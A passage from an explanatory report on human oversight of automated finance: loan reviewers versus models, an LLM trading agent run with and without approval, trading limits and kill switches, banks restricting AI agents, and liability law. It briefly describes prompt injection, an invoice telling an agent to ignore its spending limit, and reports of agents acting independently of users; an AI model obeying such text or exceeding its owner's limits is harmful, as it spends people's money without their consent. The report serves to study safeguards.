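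Reviewers have much more power at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers approved there in 2024. A statistical model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks to the borrower online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

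| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers often changed the model's recommendations, and the model had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans they approved. Chen and colleagues estimate that the changes increased profit by an average of about 0.2% of the amount lent, but reduced profit on 43% of the loans.

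Whether the officers increased profit depends on assumptions, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had followed the model. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have been equally likely to default under the model's terms. For loans the model would have refused, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average rate. This second assumption lowers the model's average interest rate from 18.15% to 16.39%. If profit is proportional to the interest rate, using 18.15% would raise the model's estimated profit to about 13,400 yuan, slightly more than the officers earned. A draft from December 2025 found that officers reduced profit on average, and a different assumption about interest rates may explain the reversal.

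The officers also set credit limits 27% higher than the model recommended but earned only about 9% more profit. If the company could have lent the difference to other borrowers on similar terms, the model's recommendations would probably have been more profitable overall.

Officers in the study added 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more profit, depending on the measure, when their notes contained soft information. For example, one wrote that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, which changes what the lawsuit implies about the risk. Officers did worse by 0.6 to 1 point when they came from the borrower's hometown, when distance made it hard to supervise the employee who had prepared the application, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. Signs of fatigue or distrust of the model were associated with losses of 0.2 to 1.5 points. One officer told the researchers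 that with over ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model".

The hometown result is fairly convincing because borrowers were randomly assigned to officers. The result for soft information is less convincing, because officers chose what to write down and may have written more about cases they had examined carefully. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers formally by their default rates as well as their number of approvals. Soft information then added more profit and conflicts of interest did less damage, but the effects of fatigue and distrust got worse.

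### When disagreement improves a decision

In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan decisions, Tian Lu of Arizona State University and his co-authors varied whether human evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm was already very accurate, so evaluators improved the results by correcting a fairly small number of its mistakes, and those who disagreed with it too often made the results worse. Lu describes the experiment in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

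The evaluators' corrections were most useful when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. For instance, it might refuse an applicant for unstable income while also listing a steady salary in her favour. Seeing the reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree, though they did not disagree much more often. They wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu told ASU News the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell whether the gain would cover the cost of the evaluators' time.

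In another experiment, at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. But Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people adjusted too far towards an AI's predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations. A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so explanations probably help only if they give the reviewer something to check against the file.

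### A banker's name on the advice

Yang and colleagues also ran their own experiment at a German savings bank. They trained an AI on about a million past personal loans to predict which would default, and it was right 73% of the time. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each judged ten loans, before and after seeing the AI's risk ratings. The bankers made the final recommendation on whether to invest in each loan, and could earn €10 for a correct one.

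The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in only 70% of cases, so they were not simply copying it. Their recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging by the reported significance level, the data are compatible with the bankers being anywhere from about 8 points worse than the AI to about 2 points better, so a large improvement from the bankers is unlikely, at least for these loans. They saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and could not phone the borrower.

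In the second stage, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest in ten of the loans. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. Customers followed the advice about 15 percentage points more often when a banker had taken part. Some of the advice differed between the groups, but on the four loans where it was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker and 68% without. A third group, told only about the banker, followed the advice about as often as the group told about both, so customers do not seem to have trusted the combination more than a banker alone.

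This extra trust helped the customers because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues warn that it would hurt them if the advice were bad. If only 40% of recommendations were right, nine of every 15 extra decisions to follow the advice would be wrong. A bank could truthfully say that a person had approved every recommendation and still mislead customers about how reliable the advice was.

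### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Green made a similar argument about government in his 2022 paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examined 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then legitimise a faulty system, because officials feel safe adopting it and can blame the reviewer when it fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works.

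A defender of human review can reply that tests before launch also miss things, such as facts about an individual that no database contains or a change in conditions a year later. Real review also limits how many people a faulty system can harm, even if the reviewers never catch an error. The slower procedure that Robodebt replaced had this advantage.

This is a good defence of review that takes time and can uncover new facts. It doesn't justify having an employee approve a case every few seconds, which barely slows the software and adds no information. Green's criticism seems right about such policies. An agency could meet his demand for evidence by planting false cases, counting how many its reviewers catch, and publishing the result.

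### A trading agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes one of the few cases in which the same financial agent has run both with and without human approval. AllPath is a personal trading agent built on language models. Since August 2026 it has run a *paper account*, which uses real market prices but no real money. Every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours, a fixed-rule program compares the agent's trading rules with current prices. Each night, a language model reviews the day and can propose changes to the trading rules.

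Software checks every proposal before it can take effect. A proposal must start from the current version of the rules, and it can't give the agent more authority or switch off monitoring. These checks can't establish whether a change is wise.

From 11 to 27 August, Zhang, the agent's operator, also had to approve each change proposed in the nightly review. Zhang approved four and rejected two. One of the approved changes fixed a serious mistake that the agent had found in a strategy for buying Nvidia shares. The strategy's target was 20% of the portfolio, written as 0.2, but one of its rules for buying more shares set a limit of 12, intended as 12%. The program interpreted this as 1,200%, so the limit could never have stopped a purchase.

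Both rejected proposals came after prices had risen. The agent had planned to buy shares in chip companies if they became cheaper, but then proposed buying near the current price. Zhang believed that chip stocks move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. Both proposals had passed every software check. Zhang does not report the account's returns, so there is no way to tell whether the vetoes prevented errors or good trades. There were also only six proposals, so even if they were a random sample of what the agent might propose, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

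Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a proposal, and one waited more than three days over a weekend. From the evening of 27 August until 2 October, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval, usually within about two minutes. The agent made 56 changes in this period, 32 in the paper account and 24 in a second account that mirrored Zhang's real holdings but could not place orders. The software checks rejected none of them.

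Those changes added 19 trading rules. Zhang later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after the agent added them. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and Zhang removed from all four on 8 September. The removals therefore represent at most eight separate judgements. The agent also edited 67 conditions in existing rules, and Zhang never changed any of them back.

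Zhang interprets the removals as human oversight that was delayed rather than lost. In the terms of the first section, the human moved from in the loop to on the loop. The delay matters because an unwanted rule can trade until somebody notices it. In eight days, the program would have compared such a rule with market prices between 30 and 150 times. With real money, removing the rule would not have undone any trades it had made. But Zhang points out that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, because an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons.

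During the same weeks, Zhang still had to approve changes that came out of conversations with the agent. Of 57 such proposals, Zhang approved 53 and rejected one, and newer versions replaced the other three. The rejection rate was far lower than two in six, but many of these proposals probably reflected what Zhang had just asked for.

The case can't show which arrangement is safer. Zhang was the operator and an author of the paper, and wrote down the reasons for the two vetoes some weeks after making them. The simulated account held no real money, which may have made Zhang more relaxed. The period with approval came first, so the market had changed by the time approval ended. A better test would use several operators, randomly assign each proposed change to approval or immediate use, and compare the results.

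### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch only the errors that the information available to her can reveal. Suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong payments in the first example are wrong because a fraudster changed the supplier's account details, and that the new details look normal on the screen. A reviewer who sees only the screen can catch at most the other eight, however carefully she looks. If she can phone the suppliers on numbers she already had, she can catch all 20. The loan officers in China had a comparable source of information in their half-hour conversation with each borrower, but the bankers in Germany did not.

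Review is also limited by time. If five people must review 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, they have about 14 seconds for each. Suppose the decisions contain 20 errors and the reviewers catch 20% of them, or four, at that speed. If the firm sent them only the 500 most doubtful cases, they would have nearly five minutes for each. If those cases contained 12 of the errors and the reviewers caught 70%, the same staff would stop about eight, twice as many. They would not see the other eight errors, so the firm should also give them a small random sample of the remaining cases to learn what its selection misses.

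A reviewer must also be able to refuse a case without harming her own interests. The Chinese lender displayed its officers' approvals in real time on a large screen, and officers who had fallen behind made changes that were less profitable. A firm can create the same pressure by accident if approving a case takes one click and refusing it means writing a report. The authority to refuse is of little use without better information. Michigan's investigators could reject the accusations MiDAS generated, but agency staff often relied on the same averaged wages as the software.

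Finally, the screen has to be accurate. AllPath had several failures of this kind, and no software check stopped them. For days, all four of its active strategies were marked as drafts, so the program did not monitor them and their *stop-loss* rules, which sell a holding when its price falls too far, could not work. Every page displayed the strategies as normal. On another occasion, the screen showed the time the agent submitted an order as the time of the trade, and Zhang misunderstood the position for 17 hours.

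In a third case, the broker's system sent a reply that looked successful but contained no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five rules that could each trigger only once, although no trades existed. A person approving the next decision from that record would have relied on false information. Zhang found the problem by reading the agent's journal and changed the software to treat any reply without an order number as an error.

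## Limits, delays and stop controls built into financial systems

Code can block some errors without anyone reviewing each transaction. A £5,000 limit works as well on the ten-thousandth payment of the day as on the first, but it won't stop payment of a fake £640 invoice. Financial firms therefore use several safeguards in sequence, each designed to catch a different kind of error.

Suppose a fund's program sends a broker an order to buy 1,000 shares at about $50 each. The broker's computers check the order and pass it to an exchange. The table follows this order through the safeguards that may apply to it. The rows on delays and reversal use payments instead, because those safeguards matter more for payments.

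| Safeguard | An error it stops or repairs | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A program with no right to trade sends an order | The approved program buys the wrong share |
| Price limit | The program offers $500 a share | It offers $52 when $50 would do |
| Size limit | The program orders a million shares | It sends a thousand wrong orders for 1,000 shares each |
| Duplicate check | The program sends the same order twice | It repeats the order with a slightly different quantity |
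| Delay or confirmation | The payer notices a wrong payment before it leaves | Nobody looks at the payment during the delay |
| Monitoring | A position grows much faster than usual | Small losses build up over months |
| Shutdown | A faulty program is about to send more orders | It has already made bad trades |
| Reversal | An honest recipient returns a wrong payment | A fraudster has already spent the money |

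### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

The American requirements come from Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule under which the SEC later penalised Knight. The SEC adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and the text is in the Code of Federal Regulations at *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). The European Commission set more detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6.

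An American broker may give trading access only to people and accounts it has approved in advance, and must block orders for securities that a customer is not allowed to trade. Under RTS 6, someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm. Before the algorithm starts trading, the firm must also limit the number of securities and exchanges it can use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up.

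The American rule requires a broker to reject orders that exceed "appropriate" prices or sizes, individually or over a short period, and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a total credit or capital threshold. The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker sets its own limits.

A limit on total purchases can stop a series of small orders, such as the thousand in the table, that a limit on each order would allow. If the broker allows $1 million per order, a faulty program can send 1,000 orders of $50,000 each and buy $50 million of shares. If the broker also limits the fund's total purchases to $2 million, it would reject the 41st order. In 2022, Citigroup's London desk had limits on single stocks but none on the whole basket.

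RTS 6 requires limits on price, value and volume, and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. It also requires a throttle, which counts how often an automated strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This would stop a program stuck in a fast loop, but one that repeats its mistake slowly might never reach the preset number.

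The American rule also requires controls against duplicate orders. These controls are hard to design because an order-splitting program like Knight's SMARS is supposed to send many identical orders. Reference numbers help, as they do with payments, if the program reuses the same number when it retries a failed order.

A limit is of little use if the customer it restrains can raise it, so American brokers must keep the financial limits under their "direct and exclusive control". A broker may hand some of the regulatory checks, such as those for restricted securities, to a customer that is also a registered broker. SEC staff guidance allows this only if that customer is better placed to do the checks and is not trading for itself, according to the National Law Review. The original broker remains responsible, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.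 In the EU, a firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must run their orders through its own checks, and only that firm may set or change the limits.

The client cannot override these limits, but the firm that sets them can in some cases. RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, if the risk department verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

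Payments can often wait longer than trades. The bakery's bank could hold any payment above £5,000 to a new account for 24 hours and ask the owner to confirm it, although a fraudster who knows the threshold can avoid the hold by asking for two payments of £3,200. Citibank's staff noticed the mistaken Revlon payment after about 15 hours, so a one-day hold would probably have kept the money in the bank, but it would also have delayed the interest that Revlon did owe.

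The EU's European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed these controls after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets. ESMA (2026) reports that most firms had built them in, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". It also says that the algorithmic trading rules apply if an algorithm chose an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a trader approves each order.

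### Monitoring, shutdown and reversal

Once orders reach the market, RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor them in real time, with alerts appearing within five seconds. Monitoring can't replace automatic limits, because a faulty program can lose large sums before anyone reacts. At Knight's average pace, it would make about 7,400 trades and lose about $850,000 in five seconds, then lose another $20 million if someone took two more minutes to react.

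Firms must also compare their own trading records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time where the data allow it. This can reveal trades that the firm's system missed or recorded wrongly, but not that the program bought the wrong share, since both sets of records will show the same trade.

For emergencies, RTS 6 requires *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order so that it can stop one faulty program without cancelling everyone's orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button connected to all its systems, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any chosen part of them. The American rule requires brokers to limit their exposure but does not mention a kill switch.

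Cancelling orders doesn't stop a program from sending new ones, so firms must also be able to shut down the algorithm itself. They must do this without causing disorder in the market, and they need a plan for any positions the algorithm leaves open. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of shares and has sold short $10 million of index futures as protection against a market fall. A program starts closing both positions, but someone stops it after it has sold the shares and before it has bought back the futures. The fund is left with only the short position, so a 5% rise in the index would cost it about $500,000.

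A trading firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent, according to ESMA's 2026 briefing. If the firm had to contact the supplier first, a faulty algorithm might do its damage before the supplier responded.

Reversing a transaction is the least dependable safeguard. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the software company Wealth.com, says there is "no undo button on a wire transfer." The sender can ask for the money back, as Citibank did, but may not get it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies.

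Exchanges can cancel trades made at extreme prices. After the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges cancelled trades made more than 60% away from pre-crash prices, so someone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. A lower threshold would have rescued more sellers but harmed other traders. For example, a trader who bought at $20 and resold at $45 would owe shares he no longer had if the exchange cancelled only his purchase.

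### Exchange circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far, whereas the safeguards described so far apply to one firm or client. During most of the trading day in the United States, share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Other circuit breakers apply to a single share.

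The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU exchanges to have "mechanisms to manage volatility" and to limit how many orders each member can send per second. In April 2025 ESMA proposed more specific rules. CMS's *ESMA's Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* says these would require exchanges to use trading halts, price collars or similar mechanisms and to publish information about them. The thresholds for these mechanisms should reflect factors such as how easily a security trades and how volatile it is, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025). For example, a 5% threshold might never halt trading in a stable share but could halt it in a volatile one several times a week.

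A pause in trading gives traders time to check their programs and buyers time to notice that prices are low. The 2010 flash crash offers some evidence for this. According to the American regulators' staff report, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and futures prices then steadied and began to recover. But the pause covered only futures, and many individual shares hit their lowest prices in the following minutes. A pause in one market may therefore not stop the problem in another.

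Circuit breakers can also encourage people to sell. Suppose the market is down 5% and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 7%. An investor who needs cash by evening has a reason to sell now, even if she expects prices to recover tomorrow. If many investors sell for this reason, they push the market towards the threshold. This is called the *magnet effect*.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this explanation. Its new system paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first to the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities then suspended the system, four days after it had started. These events suggest that placing two thresholds so close together was a mistake, although they don't prove that the thresholds made the fall worse, because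 investors had other reasons to sell.

The benefit of trading pauses is hard to measure. Exchanges pause trading when prices are already falling sharply, so comparing days with and without a pause mostly compares bad days with ordinary ones.

### The cost of stopping sound orders

A tighter limit catches more errors but also stops more sound orders. Say a firm sends 100,000 orders a year, and each sound order it stops costs $150 in staff time and missed prices. These invented figures compare two limits:

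| Limit per order | Sound orders stopped per year | Cost of stopping them | Expected losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 200 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| $250,000 | 5,000 | $750,000 | $700,000 |

Lowering the limit prevents another $100,000 of losses but costs another $720,000. Staff also have to release about 20 sound orders every working day instead of fewer than one. They will probably start releasing orders without checking them, and then the lower limit may not prevent the extra losses.

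The worst false stops prevent someone from reducing risk. If a fund owns $10 million of a share when bad news arrives, a $1 million order limit blocks an order to sell the whole holding. If the override takes ten minutes and the price falls another 3% in that time, the limit has cost the fund $300,000. A price limit can do similar harm if it is still based on the old price and rejects sales at the new, lower one.

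People may also cause new errors while working around a false stop, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018 when they resubmitted a rejected purchase but not the sale meant to offset it.

One solution is to base the limit on the position that would remain after the trade. The fund could then sell its whole holding immediately, because it would have no shares left. But this would also allow a mistaken sale of the whole holding. The limit also depends on accurate records, and the trading agent AllPath recorded orders that the broker had never placed.

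### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent can break a spending limit that exists only as an instruction. If the bakery's owner tells an agent never to spend more than £700 on flour, it will probably obey, but it could misread the instruction. A fraudster could also hide text in an invoice telling the agent to ignore the limit, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Allen and colleagues argue that safeguards inside the model will be inadequate as agents gain more autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that the surrounding system needs its own defences. Several of them work for cryptocurrency companies, and they favour cryptographic tools, but an ordinary spending cap enforced by a bank would fit their argument just as well.

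A *spending mandate* puts the owner's instruction in a form that other companies' software can check. The September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol has two main kinds. If the customer is present, she approves a *cart mandate*, which lists the exact items and price. If she will be away, she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand that sets conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit, and the agent may buy once those conditions are met. Her cryptographic signature lets the seller and the payment company verify that she approved the mandate and that nobody has changed it since.

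The signature on a mandate doesn't show that the agent understood what the buyer wanted. Suppose she allows flour purchases of up to £700 each until the end of December. The mandate rules out a £6,400 order, but the agent could still buy the wrong flour for £690. Unless she had also capped the total, it could do this 20 times and spend £13,800. The mandate restrains the agent only if somebody else's software refuses purchases outside it.

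*Read-only access* is stricter, because it lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. The agent could not lock up the customer's rent money in a one-year account, but it could still misread her balance and advise her to do so herself, or leak her data. Schwab, an American broker, is developing read-only connections using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the restriction comes from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the standard.

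A bank can also let an agent prepare a payment but require a person to authorise it. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October 2026 that his bank was working with AI providers on this kind of authorisation for money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank should show the amount and recipient on its own screen, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. The customer could still approve a payment to a fraudster's account.

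### The American banks' restrictions in October 2026

All of these permissions depend on the bank knowing that it is dealing with an agent. Some customers had simply given agents their passwords. An agent that logs in this way has all of the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and the bank has no separate record of what it did, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). The article links the banks' response to the launch of Muse, a personal assistant from Meta, several weeks earlier. It describes four institutions' policies:

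| Institution | Policy on outside agents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | They may not log in with a customer's password | Read-only data through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorised agents | Read-only connections, still in development |
| Citigroup | They may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through certain providers |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but new terms from 24 November | Use at the customer's own risk |

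Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, that Bank of America had also restricted agents and that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking them. Mills's unnamed sources described agents that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. They also said that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions, which makes it hard to know how many of these cases were errors. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

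The reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. It also cites a banking source who told Reuters that access is not automatically unauthorised if the customer chose to share her password. Schwab's chief executive put the number of blocked attempts at 10 to 20 a week. That figure doesn't show what the blocked agents would have done, or how many others gained access unnoticed.

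Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that agents could automatically move money from current accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate put the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year. The safety concerns may still be sincere, since a bank can fear both fraud and the loss of cheap deposits. But a customer who wanted her agent to find a better rate would count the block as a false stop, while her bank might profit from it.

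A customer with $10,000 in such an account would earn an extra $320 to $490 a year from the higher rates. If the only risk were the agent losing the whole $10,000, she would gain on average as long as the chance of that loss was below roughly 3% to 5% a year. The true chance could be far lower, but it can't be determined from the banks' reports of blocked logins. Even if it were 1%, many customers would reasonably refuse to risk all their savings for a few hundred dollars.

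With better ways to identify agents, banks could give them limited access instead of blocking them or allowing full access. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. A bank could then give the agent its own spending cap and keep a separate record of its actions, though the bank would still need a way to detect agents that don't identify themselves.

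## Who answers for an error: rules, court decisions and contracts

If every safeguard fails and a payment of $6,400 leaves an account instead of $640, the questions are who pays the loss, who can be punished, who must explain the decision and who can correct it. The answers often differ. A lender that wrongly refuses the baker a loan may have to explain the refusal and can reverse it, but the baker bears the cost of going without the money, and usually nobody is punished.

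| | An employee's mistake | The firm's own software | A customer's AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the loss? | Usually the employer | Usually the firm | Often the customer |
| Who can be punished? | The employee, a senior manager or the firm | A senior manager or the firm | Unclear, because the agent's maker may not be a regulated financial firm |
| Who must explain? | The firm | The firm, and sometimes the supplier of a score | The bank can show the payment but not the agent's reasons |
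| Who can correct it? | The firm, if it can recover the money | The firm, on the same condition | The customer or her bank, on the same condition |

The first two columns are similar because the law generally treats what a clerk does at work as the bank's own act. A program has no money and nobody can sue it, so the firm that runs it pays for its errors. Knight and Citigroup both did, and both also paid penalties. This approach is harder to apply to a customer's agent because the bank did not choose the agent and usually has no contract with the company that made it.

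### Two programs and an absurd price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided what happens when two programs make a contract that no person would have agreed to. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. That program could no longer read prices elsewhere, so it stopped placing new orders for ether, a cryptocurrency priced here in bitcoin.

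By 19 April few orders were left. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange constantly estimated the cost of buying it back at the prices on offer. Because there were so few sellers, the estimate jumped. The exchange then flagged the customers as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from other orders on the exchange, but used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin, about 250 times their market value.

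Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was "irreversible". A risk statement on its website reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the statement was not part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid under the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, which can make a contract void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. But no person on either side knew about these trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

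Four of the five judges ruled that Quoine had broken its contract. They included a former Chief Justice of Australia, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). One of the majority's two reasons for rejecting the mistake argument was that the customers were not mistaken about a term. Both programs had worked as designed in arriving at the price. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, and a wrong assumption about the circumstances does not make a contract void at common law.

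Second, even if there had been a mistake about a term, B2C2 did not know of it. Both programs followed fixed rules (the court calls them *deterministic*), so the majority looked at what the programmer knew. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake.

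Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote the program, had included the fallback price mainly to keep it running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He had reduced the price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered customers with borrowed ether. The morning after the trades, he e-mailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown and asked it to call urgently, which suggests that he had not set the price as a trap.

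Critics of the trial judgment had objected that this test would protect anyone who trades by algorithm, because a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that the programmer only needs to have foreseen the type of mistake. Anything he learns after writing the program also counts, up to the moment the contract is made. If Boonen had noticed the exchange's fault on 18 April and left his program running to profit from it, B2C2 might have lost.

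The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades and their circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Mance thought that equity, the part of the law concerned with fairness, should then allow the trades to be reversed. In his view, the doctrine had to adapt to programs that trade without people, and should not depend on what the programmer knew when writing the code.

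Mance's approach gives the more sensible result in this case, because B2C2 had done nothing to earn 3,000 bitcoin. But it is harder to apply to a price that is 30% wrong than to one that is 250 times too high, and traders need to know which trades will stand. A contract term that cancels trades beyond a fixed distance from the market price would reverse extreme errors and let traders know the limit in advance. Quoine had written a vaguer term of this kind but failed to make it binding.

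The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents. The people who train a language model can't predict what price it will offer in a given situation, so their knowledge is of little help in judging a particular trade. Suppose an agent writes in its log that "the seller has probably misplaced a decimal point" and then buys, and its owner has not read the log. The court did not have to decide whether such an owner knows about the mistake. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the doctrine applies to such systems when no person is involved in the decision.

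### European rights over automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still decide this way if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law allows it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must let the applicant get a person involved, give her side and contest the decision.

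Most of this concerns explanation and correction. If the lender breaks the rules, a regulator can fine it and the applicant can claim compensation for the damage. If the lender follows the rules and its model still wrongly predicts that she will default, she can ask for another decision but is not owed any money for the first.

The word "solely" leaves a gap when one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rules by making that argument, while the bank might not know how the agency had calculated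 the score.

In the first section's example, the lender refuses anyone whose estimated default probability exceeds 9%. If an outside agency supplied that estimate, then under this ruling the agency would probably count as making the decision. For applicants between 6% and 9%, whom an underwriter phones, the answer depends on how much the call can change the outcome. If the underwriter follows the estimate in nearly every case, Article 22 may still apply.

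In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A complicated formula is not enough. It may help to tell an applicant how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed without a missed payment in March.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules. For most automated decisions, a lender no longer has to meet one of the three exceptions. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The applicant must still receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, get human intervention and contest it. The Act describes a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a person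 signs without considering it should still count as solely automated.

Under the change, a person reviews the decision after it is made instead of before, and only if the applicant complains. This saves a lot of staff time, but few of the accused in Michigan appealed, which suggests that many wrongly refused applicants will never ask for a review.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the applicant, while the EU AI Act puts duties on the companies that build and use the software. The Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system. The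 lender must choose overseers who have the necessary skill, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. A lender could comply with a human on the loop, as long as that person can detect problems and intervene. Article 14 covers the baker's personal loan, but not a loan to her bakery if the bakery is a company. The AI Act also does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so fixed-rule software that refuses a loan may fall outside Article 14 but still be covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Robodebt's averaging would probably have been outside the Act for the same reason.

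### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law depends less on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It is not enough to say that they failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards.

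A statistical model doesn't produce reasons by itself, so the lender has to derive them. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Here are some invented scores for the baker:

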